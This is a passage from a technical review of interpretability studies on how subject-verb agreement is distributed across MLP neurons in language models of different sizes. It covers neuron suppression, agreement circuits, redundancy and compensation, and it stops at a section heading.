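Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. They looked for "Rosetta neurons", which are MLP neurons that recur across independently trained models. They ran two models on the same 10 million tokens and correlated the activations of each neuron in one model with those of each neuron in the other. Two neurons counted as a match if each was the one the other correlated with most strongly.

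The number of matches grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, but their share of all neurons is only a third to a half as large. Untrained models had few matches and no such trend.

Rosetta neurons also became more selective in larger Pythia models, while the other neurons remained unselective at every size. An average over all neurons would not show this difference. Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity by comparing each neuron's output vector with the vectors that score the words in the vocabulary, to see whether the neuron favoured a few words strongly or many words weakly.

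They explain the pattern with a mathematical model in which features, such as the topic or grammar of a text, compete for a limited number of neurons. The importance of a feature falls with its rank r in proportion to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. For each feature, a score s compares how much of the variation in its best neuron comes from the feature and how much comes from everything else. If a network divides its capacity so as to predict text as well as possible, the score is

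s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cut-off r₀, and zero for the rest. In a large network, r₀^β grows in proportion to the number of neurons, so s + 1 does too. Suppose three quarters of the variation in a neuron comes from one feature, which gives a score of 3. With ten times as many neurons, the score would rise to 39, and the feature would account for 97.5 percent of the variation in its best neuron.

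Grammatical number affects most English sentences, so it should rank high among the features. The model then predicts that a larger network represents number more cleanly in a single neuron. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger models simply spread agreement over more neurons. But a neuron that represents number cleanly isn't necessarily influential, and Dravid and colleagues tested the effect of removing Rosetta neurons only in Pythia-160M. Their measure of selectivity also suits neurons for particular words better than neurons for number, since a plural neuron may slightly favour thousands of verbs.

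They also found that the additional Rosetta neurons in larger Pythia models tended to respond to code and mathematics, while general prose became less common among the texts that activated them most. They used a single neuron from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages, and it found almost all of the JavaScript (an F1 score of 0.98). This fits the idea that larger models may use many of their extra neurons for something other than agreement.

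### Suppression in recent model families

Results from newer models don't show a steady decline in neurons' influence with model size, though they come from tasks other than agreement. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) ranked neurons by their importance for a task and suppressed more and more of them. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B both lost accuracy sharply between the top 100 and the top 1,000 neurons. That range is too broad to rule out a moderate difference between the two sizes.

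Differences between families were easier to see. Accuracy began to fall when between the top 10 and the top 100 neurons were suppressed in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, but only around the top 1,000 in Gemma-4-E4B and Olmo-3-7B. GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model in the comparison, lost accuracy on school mathematics in the same range as the first two models and changed little on the other tasks. Larger models did not consistently need more neurons suppressed before they lost accuracy, so size did not determine how many were needed.

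*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports finding four critical neurons in each of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model failed only when all four were masked together. The failure affected language in general, as measured by perplexity, so it doesn't show how either model handles grammatical agreement.

### Number signals beyond single neurons

A larger model could also keep a strong signal for grammatical number but spread it across several neurons. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) looked for such signals with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal state from a small selection of directions, called features. A feature can combine many neurons or residual units, so it may capture a pattern that none of them represents alone.

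In Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found features for plural nouns, plural subjects and an upcoming plural verb. After a prompt such as "the men in the park", the model normally continues with a plural verb such as "are" or "have". When they removed the plural features from the model's state at the subject noun, it produced singular verbs instead. Adding them had the reverse effect. The singular features worked less well, and they infer that the model marks nouns as plural and treats those without the mark as singular. BERT's plural neuron likewise had a stronger effect than its singular one.

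They obtained similar results in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which has more than 100 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. The three models belong to different families, so this isn't a controlled comparison of sizes, but it shows that a model larger than LLaMA-2-7B can depend on a number signal that experimenters can find and remove. If that signal is spread over many neurons, suppressing one to three of them could have little effect even though removing the whole signal changes the verb.

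## Small sets of neurons that remain decisive in large models

The effect of suppressing a few neurons depends on how many neurons carry the signal for grammatical number. In a model with hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons, that could be 50 or 50,000. Two studies from 2026 looked for the smallest set that controls subject-verb agreement in models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, and usually found sets of fewer than 200 neurons. Searches for units that all of a model's language ability depends on also found very small sets, in models with up to 72 billion parameters. These results bear on the second premise of the argument from relative importance, which is that the most important neurons have smaller shares in a larger model.

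### Agreement neurons in two sizes of Pythia

Yao and colleagues studied one training run of Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M that started from different random seeds. They used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors".

They first ranked all MLP neurons at the position of the subject noun. A neuron's score is its activation multiplied by the derivative of the agreement gap with respect to that activation, which estimates how much of the gap the neuron provides. To get less noisy derivatives, they used a method called relevance patching (RelP), which treats the model's non-linear steps as linear around the current input. They then intervened on the top-ranked neurons and measured necessity, the fraction of the gap that mean ablation removes, and sufficiency:

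sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G_other)

G is the average gap on the original sentences, and G_swap is the gap after copying in the neurons' activations from the counterpart sentence. G_other is the gap on the counterpart, which is negative because it compares the same two verb forms in the same order. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, G is 3.48 and G_other is −3.48, so a set of neurons has a necessity of 50 percent if mean ablation lowers the gap to 1.74. It has a sufficiency of 50 percent if the swap lowers the gap to zero, meaning the model no longer prefers either form.

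The table shows how many top-ranked neurons it took to reach 50 percent on both measures. The counts are approximate because Yao and colleagues tested set sizes in powers of two and interpolated. Two of the smaller models were unstable, with sudden rises in loss during training.

| Training step | Pythia-1B | Pythia-410M, median of eight stable runs | Range of the stable runs | Two unstable runs |
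|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 473 | 345–766 | 491 and 446 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 51 | 29–311 | 35 and 349 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 20 | 14–178 | 14 and 160 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 16 | 9–58 | 12 and 35 |
| 143,000 (end) | 31 | 14 | 6–58 | 30 and 255 |

At the end of training, 31 of the 131,072 MLP neurons in Pythia-1B (0.024 percent) were enough. The median for the eight stable runs of Pythia-410M was 14 of 98,304 (0.014 percent). One run of Pythia-1B can't establish that larger models spread agreement over more neurons, because two of the stable Pythia-410M runs needed more neurons than it did, and the number needed differed almost tenfold between runs of the same size. This variation also makes it hard to compare GPT-2 with LLaMA-2, because Niu and colleagues had only one trained copy of each.

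The counts also allow a rough estimate of the effect of suppressing a single neuron. If the 31 neurons in Pythia-1B contributed equally to half of its gap, each would account for 0.056, and removing one would make the correct verb about 5 percent less probable relative to the incorrect one. For the run that needed only six neurons, the same calculation with a typical gap of 3.4 gives a drop of about 25 percent. Real neurons contribute unequally, so the top one would have a larger effect than these averages. Even so, the fall of at most 7 percent that Niu and colleagues saw after suppressing one neuron in LLaMA-2 is close to what an average neuron in the Pythia-1B set would cause, though Pythia-1B is only about a seventh as large as that LLaMA-2 model.

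### How training concentrates agreement

Pythia-1B had learned agreement by step 2,000, less than 2 percent of the way through training, but at that point it took 555 neurons to reach the 50 percent mark. At step 18,000, Yao and colleagues counted a set of only 21, and 18 of those neurons were still in the set at the end of training.

They also compared early and late training using a fixed number of neurons, as most suppression experiments do. They tested the 16 top-ranked neurons against a pool of 1,024, each combined with the main attention heads. The 16 neurons provided 12 percent of the necessity that the whole pool added to the heads at step 2,000, and 52 percent at the end of training. For sufficiency, the share rose from 18 to 65 percent. Editing 16 neurons would thus have had a much weaker effect early in training, although the model had the same number of neurons throughout.

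Concentration therefore depends on training as well as size. Models of different sizes may also go through this process at different speeds, so they can be at different stages after the same number of steps. Models from different families differ even more in their training. If agreement is less concentrated in LLaMA-2 than in GPT-2, the reason could be training rather than the larger number of neurons.

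The sets didn't always shrink. In one unstable run, the set grew from 35 to 255 neurons late in training, and only one of the original neurons remained in it. That model lost much of its ability to handle agreement and then relearned it, apparently with too little training left to concentrate it in a few neurons again. With a stricter threshold of 70 percent, the count for Pythia-1B also rose at the last checkpoint. Yao and colleagues attribute this rise to neurons that the count leaves out, located at the position where the model predicts the verb.

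They don't know why the sets usually shrink. They hypothesise that a model first produces agreement using whatever features are useful, and that this diffuse mechanism then helps a more specialised one develop. The specialised mechanism isn't necessarily more accurate. The median accuracy of the smaller models fell from 96.9 percent at step 2,000 to 91.7 percent at the end of training.

### A circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head

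For the fully trained Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues also built a circuit by hand that runs from the subject to the verb. They started with 21 candidate neurons and dropped three whose removal made little difference. Ten of the remaining 18 act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12. They respond strongly to plural nouns but hardly at all to singular nouns or words that aren't nouns. One has an average activation of 3.55 on plurals and −0.11 on singulars. An attention head in layer 13 then carries the information about grammatical number to the position where the model predicts the verb, and eight neurons in the last two layers adjust the scores of the verb forms.

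Mean ablation of the whole circuit lowered the agreement gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78 percent. Swapping in activations from the counterpart sentence reversed the model's preference, with a gap of −2.29 and a sufficiency of 83 percent. When Yao and colleagues ablated the head together with all MLP neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, the necessity rose only to 83 percent.

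Much of the effect passes through the head. Mean ablation of the head alone removed 67 percent of the gap, and a single direction in its 256-dimensional output accounted for all of that effect. These results therefore don't show that suppressing the 18 neurons without the head would remove 78 percent. The earlier count of 31 neurons is better evidence about neurons, because those 31 alone remove half of the gap.

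Five of the eight late neurons work against agreement, and mean ablation of all five widened the gap by about 25 percent. Suppressing them together with late neurons that support agreement could have almost no effect, even if each neuron mattered. Neurons like these might also explain why suppressing the plural set in LLaMA-2 made plural verbs more likely, although Niu and colleagues' search favours neurons that support the correct word.

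Suppression also works well on the ten neurons at the subject. Their activation on singular nouns is close to zero, so setting them to zero in a plural sentence has nearly the same effect as copying in their singular values. Suppressing them in a singular sentence changes almost nothing.

The circuit also works on sentences unlike those Yao and colleagues used to find it. Its necessity was between 67 and 86 percent on sentences with relative clauses, on sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and on 80 examples from Wikipedia. But its sufficiency fell to 42 percent in one test, where an adverb such as "often" came just before the verb. Yao and colleagues suspect that the late neurons are specific to verbs that directly follow a noun phrase. So a set of neurons can be decisive in one kind of sentence and much less so in another, even for the same grammatical rule.

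### Agreement circuits in larger models

Pythia-1B is much smaller than LLaMA-2-7B, but there is similar evidence from models larger than Pythia-1B. In 2024, Ferrando and Costa-jussà traced subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B and found an attention head that carries the subject's number in both English and Spanish. They also found a single neuron that contributes more than any other in one feed-forward layer.

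Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched for agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which is slightly larger than LLaMA-2-7B. They used four types of sentence. For each type, they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs and tested the resulting circuit on 40 others. Their two measures are based on D, the difference between the scores of the correct and the incorrect verb form:

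faithfulness = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_intact − D_none)

completeness = (D_rest − D_none) / (D_intact − D_none)

D_intact is the difference in the intact model, and D_none is the difference after mean ablation of every neuron. D_circuit is the difference when only the circuit's neurons keep their normal activations, and D_rest is the difference when only the circuit is ablated. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, suppose D is 5 in the intact model and 1 with all neurons ablated. If D is 4.8 with the circuit alone, the faithfulness is 0.95. If D is 1.2 without the circuit, the completeness is 0.05.

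About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly ideal values on both measures. Those 200 are about 0.04 percent of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The number of distinct neurons may be even lower, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron twice if it matters at two positions in the sentence. Completeness is the more relevant measure here because it is calculated with the circuit removed. A value near zero means that the remaining 99.96 percent of neurons could not maintain the preference for the correct verb.

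The Llama circuit is larger than the set of 31 neurons in Pythia-1B, but this isn't evidence of a trend, because the two were counted differently. The Pythia set includes only neurons at the subject and accounts for half of the gap, while the Llama circuit includes all positions and accounts for nearly the whole effect.

Arora and colleagues also built circuits from the coordinates of the MLP's output, and these had to be about 100 times as large as circuits of MLP neurons. They suggest that this is because the model applies its non-linear function to each MLP neuron separately, which favours neurons with distinct roles. No such function is applied to each coordinate of the output, so a signal need not line up with a single coordinate.

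This finding further weakens Finlayson and colleagues' evidence that larger models spread agreement more widely. They measured residual units, which are the same kind of coordinates as the feed-forward output, so a small number of MLP neurons could still produce the agreement signal even if it covers more coordinates in larger models.

Single neurons can also be decisive in a model of this size, at least for facts. Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing a given city, such as Dallas. In most of the 50 questions, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", by rescaling the activation of one neuron in layer 23 to between zero and twice its normal value.

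### Units that all of a model's language depends on

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* covers a much wider range of sizes, with 21 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. To find decisive units, it first adds random noise to the word vectors of a short text 100 times and ranks the model's units by how much their activations change on average. It then sets units to zero, one more at a time from the top of the ranking, until perplexity on the text is at least ten times its normal value.

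| Family | Units set to zero before the model failed |
|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 4 (1B), 4 (3B), 5 (8B), 7 (70B) |
| Gemma | 9 (2B), 3 (7B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 (0.5B), 11 (1.5B), 5 (3B), 10 (7B), 4 (14B), 45 (32B), 3 (72B) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 23 (1.5B), 3 (7B), 4 (14B), 28 (32B) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 3 (8B), 3 (70B) |

(Two Phi models of the same size needed 13 each.)

The number of units needed rises slightly with size in the Llama-3 family, but it less than doubles while the parameter count grows about seventyfold. The other families show no steady trend. The failures also differ in severity. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.4 to almost 4 million in the 70B Llama model, but only from 7.4 to 101 in the 32B Qwen model, which needed the most units.

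Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, used a different search and found no steady trend either. They looked for units that stay highly active on four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks, and suppressed more and more of them until the model failed. This took 22 units in Llama-3.2-1B and 30 in Llama-3.1-8B. The number rose from 57 at 0.5 billion parameters to 966 at 7 billion in the Qwen2.5 family, but fell from 387 at 0.6 billion to 126 at 8 billion in the Qwen3 family. The size of such a set evidently depends heavily on the search, since Ji and colleagues report 1,077 units for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, while the noise-based search needed only ten.

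These studies also count units in different ways. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports over 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model, but a model of that size has only about 2.4 million MLP neurons. The paper doesn't explain its count, but the total can be worked out from the rates it reports. For Llama-3-8B, five units at a rate of 2.21 per 100 million imply a total of about 226 million. In all four Llama-3 models, the implied total is about 115 times the number of values that the attention and MLP parts compute for one token (a word or piece of a word). The paper therefore probably counts each value as a new neuron at every token of a text about 115 tokens long, but this is a guess, since the text used for the search has only 30 tokens. Ji and colleagues count each row or column of a weight matrix once, including those in the attention parts, which gives 1.2 million for a Llama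 model with the same dimensions as Llama-3-8B.

Most of the critical units aren't MLP neurons at all. They belong to the down-projection, the matrix that converts the neurons' activations into the feed-forward part's output, and they appear to be coordinates of that output. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* also includes a test on the two values whose product gives an MLP neuron's activation in these models. Setting either value to zero suppresses the neuron. The damage was much smaller and depended on how many neurons the test suppressed:

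| Neurons suppressed | Rise in perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Rise in perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| top 10 | 4.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| top 1,000 | 17-fold | 37-fold |

Losing ten neurons affected the larger model less than the smaller one, but losing 1,000 affected it more. Testing only one of these counts would have given a misleading answer about the effect of model size.

A general collapse isn't evidence about grammar specifically. After losing its critical units, the 70B Llama model produced only rows of backslashes and scored zero on seven benchmarks, so it would fail any agreement test too. In another 70B model, the search found the same three units for text in English, French, German, Spanish and Chinese. Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects, so units that matter this much for Chinese text are unlikely to be specialised for agreement.

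The critical units seem to matter mainly because their values are large, not because they distinguish singular from plural. In the 70B Llama model, halving their activations raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1 and reversing the sign raised it to 26, but setting them to zero raised it to 3.9 million. If a unit used positive values for one grammatical number and negative values for the other, reversing its sign should harm agreement more than setting it to zero. Neither search would find a neuron that is decisive for agreement but barely affects perplexity.

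### Whether the top neurons lose importance with size

Results from Llama 3.1 8B count against a general rule that the most important neurons lose their influence in large models. If all of its MLP neurons contributed equally to agreement, 200 of them would account for 0.04 percent of the total. In the earlier power-law calculation, the top 200 would account for about 2 percent with an exponent of 0.5 and 43 percent with an exponent of 1. Ablating the top 200 removes nearly all of the preference that the MLP neurons provide. This suggests a steep distribution, in which adding more neurons hardly reduces the share of the top ones. The comparison is rough because mean ablation removes only the part of a neuron's contribution that varies between sentences.

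The premise could still hold for GPT-2 small and LLaMA-2-7B, since none of these studies counted agreement neurons in either model. If agreement depended on six neurons in GPT-2 small and 200 in LLaMA-2-7B, it would be highly concentrated in both, but the top neurons would probably contribute a smaller share of the effect in the larger model. Testing this would require applying the same ranking and threshold to several model sizes in one family, with several training runs per size because the runs of Pythia-410M differed so much.

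Even if the top neurons keep their share, suppressing one to three of them may do little. It took 31 neurons to remove half of the gap in Pythia-1B and about 200 to remove nearly all of it in Llama 3.1 8B. If LLaMA-2-7B has a similar circuit, Niu and colleagues probably suppressed too few neurons to disable it, since their sets contained only one and three, even if all of those neurons belonged to the circuit.

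## Redundancy and compensation between neurons

Suppressing a few neurons can have little effect even if they contribute a lot. Other neurons may already do the same job (redundancy), or later layers may change their output in a way that offsets the loss (compensation). Either would undermine the fourth premise of the argument from relative importance, that the effect of suppression is proportional to the neurons' share. There is good evidence of redundancy in a model slightly larger than LLaMA-2-7B. Compensation also occurs, but the one controlled comparison of sizes suggests it weakens in larger models.

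### How each breaks the link between share and effect

As an example of redundancy, suppose three early neurons each add 2 to a signal that marks the subject as plural. A later component adds the signal's total to the agreement gap, up to a maximum of 3.

| Neurons suppressed | Signal | Agreement gap | Drop in gap | Drop if proportional to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
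| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each neuron supplies a third of the signal, but suppressing any one of them changes nothing.

To illustrate compensation, suppose a neuron adds 2 directly to the gap, a later neuron subtracts 70 percent of what the first one adds, and the rest of the model adds 2.4. The gap is then 2 − 1.4 + 2.4 = 3. If the first neuron is set to zero, the later one has nothing to subtract, so the gap falls to 2.4. This is a drop of only 0.6, although the first neuron directly contributed 2. A backup neuron that is normally inactive but adds 1.4 when the first neuron is set to zero would also limit the drop to 0.6.

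### Finding groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons that work together, without deciding in advance what those neurons should do. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. At the last token of each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron much as Yao and colleagues did, but by the size of its estimated effect on the log probability of the model's top prediction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked pairs that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups. Seventeen neurons scored highly on more than a fifth of all prompts,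 and they treated these "always on" neurons separately.

They tested the groups on another ten million prompts by setting neurons to zero at the last token and measuring the KL divergence from the intact model's prediction. For a group to pass on a prompt, removing it had to give a KL divergence of at least 0.7, and keeping only the group and the always-on neurons in its layers had to give at most 0.2. Keeping only the always-on neurons in those layers also had to give at least 0.7, since otherwise the second condition would be too easy to meet. On 10.3 percent of prompts, at least one group of up to 128 neurons passed in at least one layer, compared with about 3 percent for groups with shuffled members. The method may have missed groups for the remaining prompts, particularly any that work across several positions.

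One group of nine neurons, each in a different layer, handles number agreement by selecting "is" or "are" after "there". The intact model gave "are" a probability close to 100 percent after "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there", but without the group it gave "is" a probability of 65 percent.

### The six neurons for words after "an"

Shilov and colleagues studied another group in more detail, in two experiments with different starting points. The group has six neurons, each in a different layer from layer 2 to layer 14. After the article "an", these neurons promote words that start with a vowel.

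In the first, they took 8,000 random prompts ending in "an" and intervened in the otherwise intact model.

| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six neurons in the group | 4.99 |
| Six random neurons | near 0 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the group and four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

Normally, almost all the probability after "an" goes to words that start with a vowel. If an edit reduced their total probability to 0.7 percent without changing their proportions, the KL divergence would be about 5. The six neurons make up 0.0013 percent of the model's MLP neurons, so removing a tiny set can have a large effect in a model of this size if the search finds the whole set. Removing the six did more damage than removing nearly every neuron in their layers. Some of the other neurons in those layers probably favour words that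 start with a consonant.

The second experiment used 100 prompts on which the group had passed the tests. Shilov and colleagues first set every MLP neuron in the six layers to zero except the group and the four always-on neurons, leaving 10 of 86,016 active. They then removed members of the group in every possible combination, still comparing the results with those of the intact model.

| Members of the group still active | Mean KL divergence |
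|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except neuron 11888 (layer 14) and neuron 3846 (layer 5) | 0.65 |
| Only neuron 11888 | 0.68 |
| Only neurons 11888 and 3846 | 0.07 |
| Only neuron 3846 and neuron 14182 (layer 12) | about 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron 11888 is the strongest on its own, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". The other neurons in these layers were already off, so they can't have made up for the loss. But later members of the group may have responded to the loss of earlier ones, so the experiment doesn't fully separate redundancy from compensation. It also doesn't measure the effect of suppressing a single neuron in an intact model, which is closer to what Niu and colleagues did in LLaMA-2.

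KL divergence can also make neurons look more redundant than they are. Suppose six neurons each add 2 to the log-odds that the next word starts with a vowel. The log-odds are 8 with all six active and −4 with none. Removing one neuron lowers the probability from 99.97 to 99.75 percent, a KL divergence of only 0.001. Removing all six lowers it to 1.8 percent, a KL divergence of 4.0. Each neuron contributes the same amount to the log-odds, but the probability starts so close to 100 percent that removing one neuron barely changes it.

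The real results roughly fit this simple addition. Converted to log-odds, they suggest contributions of about 4.6 for neuron 11888, 4 for neuron 3846 and 2 for neuron 14182. These figures are rough because the published values are averages over prompts. The group may therefore be redundant mainly in that its combined effect is larger than necessary. Measuring the change in log-odds directly would show whether the effects add up.

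Some groups of neurons work much worse when one member is removed. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The search that Niu and colleagues used scores neurons one at a time, so redundancy can also skew its results. In the invented example, each of the six neurons would score only about 0.002, although together they determine the prediction. The search could miss such a group and select a neuron that matters less but has no substitutes.

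### Compensation after ablation

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct contribution to the top word's score with how much that score dropped when the rest of the model could respond to the change.

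For layers in the middle of the model, the response restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Part of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual, and the rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top word's score but lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues trained their model without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout teaches models to compensate, but it can't be the only cause.

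Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, which are much smaller components, from models processing ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of various families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Removing a head sometimes raised the score.

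Some of this repair happens without any later neuron or attention head responding. Removing a component often makes the running state smaller. Before the final scores are computed, the state is rescaled by dividing by its size, so a smaller state leaves all remaining contributions slightly larger. If an edit removes 0.1 from an agreement gap of 3 and the rescaling then enlarges everything by 2 percent, the gap is 2.96 instead of 2.90. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling could offset around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution. In the head they examined most closely, zero ablation shrank the state on every word they tested, more consistently than mean ablation or swapping did.

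MLP neurons can also compensate for a removed attention head. In the original Llama-7B, which has as many neurons per layer as LLaMA-2-7B, Rushing and Nanda removed one attention head on the words where it contributed most. In over 40 percent of these cases, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of the head's contribution. Many of these neurons had been counteracting the head and did so less once it was removed.

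Ahmad and colleagues argue that such opposition, already present in the intact model, is the main source of compensation. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they found one MLP neuron that accounts for 53 percent of the model's preference between "true" and "false" when it judges factual statements. They varied the activations of this neuron and similar ones in three other models, and measured how much later units contributed. The contributions of 68 of 81 later units changed roughly linearly, and 52 of these units worked against the main neurons. A backup that switches on only after a loss should show a sudden jump instead.

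A weak edit can therefore mean that the neuron's net effect was already small. In the earlier example, one neuron adds 2 and another subtracts 1.4 in response, so the first neuron's net effect is 0.6 even before suppression. Suppression measures that net effect correctly, whereas relative importance overstates it by counting only the direct contribution.

Model families may also differ in how much their layers oppose each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer partly reverses the output of the one before it in five of seven families, including Llama 3 but not GPT-2. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. This opposition might weaken edits in a Llama model of any size, but they didn't test LLaMA-2. It was also strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, while most of the verb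 neurons that Niu and colleagues suppressed in GPT-2, and the singular one in LLaMA-2, are near the end.

### Compensation in larger models

If compensation grew with size, it could explain why suppression had less effect in LLaMA-2. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found the opposite in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Gupta and colleagues suppressed the attention heads that retrieve the name and split the result into four parts:

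H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution lost, measured on the difference between the two names' scores, and H is the drop that remains at the output. R comes from heads that normally lower the correct name's score and now lower it less. B is the net response of all other attention heads and feed-forward layers, and N is the effect of rescaling.

Suppressing the same number of heads would have removed different amounts in different models, so Gupta and colleagues adjusted the edits to make D similar across models. The last column gives (D − H)/D.

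| Model | Direct loss D | Remaining drop H | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models more than made up for the loss, while the two largest restored only a third of it. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar trend when they reduced the precision of the heads' weights instead of suppressing the heads. In OPT, another model family, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 41 percent at 125 million parameters to 98 percent at 6.7 billion.

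Backup heads still responded in the larger models. When Gupta and colleagues held the main backup heads in Pythia-12B at their normal output, the remaining drop grew from 0.58 to 0.88. The responses involve more heads in larger models and may partly cancel each other out, but nobody has tested whether they do.

The evidence covers one task and one training run per model size, and it concerns attention heads rather than MLP neurons. But if agreement neurons behave the same way, compensation should make suppression more effective in larger models. It then could not explain the difference that Niu and colleagues reported, because it would have the opposite effect.

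### Telling the explanations apart

A weak effect from suppressing a neuron isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a silent backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in an intact model, with the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone. The difference appears only after the main component is removed.

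Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate's effect both with the main components present and with them removed. They tested this on GPT-2 small with a name task like the one in Pythia. The gap between the two names' scores was originally 2.57, and removing the three main heads changed it by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Their method ranked the known backups far above most other heads, while the best method that used only the intact model did little better than chance.

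Joint removal alone doesn't distinguish redundancy from compensation, because either can make the combined effect larger than the sum of the separate effects. To tell them apart, an experimenter also has to hold later components at their normal output, as Gupta and colleagues did. Taken one at a time, the explanations predict the following changes in the agreement gap.

| Test | Redundancy | Compensation | Low relative importance |
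|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the neuron and measure later components | little change | they offset the loss | little change |
| Suppress it with later components held at their normal output | effect stays small | effect grows | effect stays small |
| Suppress it together with likely substitutes | more than the sum of separate effects | more than the sum of separate effects | about the sum of separate effects |

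The tests should use the agreement gap rather than KL divergence. As with the six "an" neurons, the KL divergence from suppressing several neurons together can exceed the sum of the divergences from suppressing each one alone, even when the neurons act independently.

Niu and colleagues ran none of these tests, but their singular verb neuron in LLaMA-2 affects the prediction only directly, so neither redundancy nor compensation, apart from the final rescaling, can hide its contribution to the agreement gap. The small effect of suppressing it means that the neuron contributes little to predicting the verbs, unless they were already almost certain. That would fit low relative importance, but the search may also have missed stronger neurons or a group that matters only as a whole.

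## What differs between BERT and LLaMA-2 besides size

LLaMA-2's singular verb neuron contributes little to the choice of verb, but the model's size may not be the reason. BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 come from three model families that differ in several ways besides size, and Niu and colleagues suppressed a much smaller fraction of the neurons in LLaMA-2 than in GPT-2. Most of these differences would make suppression seem to have less effect in LLaMA-2 even if size did not matter.

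| Difference | BERT and GPT-2 small | LLaMA-2-7B | Likely influence on the measured effect in LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words the model can use | both sides (BERT), left only (GPT-2) | left only | weaker than in BERT, none relative to GPT-2 |
| Activation function | plain | gated | weaker |
| Layers | 12 | 32 | weaker, mainly for early neurons |
| Tokeniser | a different one in each | a third one | unclear |
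| Training text | less | far more | unclear |
| Probability of the correct word before suppression | probably lower | probably higher | weaker in percentages |
| Singular verb neurons suppressed | 3 (BERT), 5 (GPT-2) | 1 | weaker |

### Predicting a hidden word or the next word

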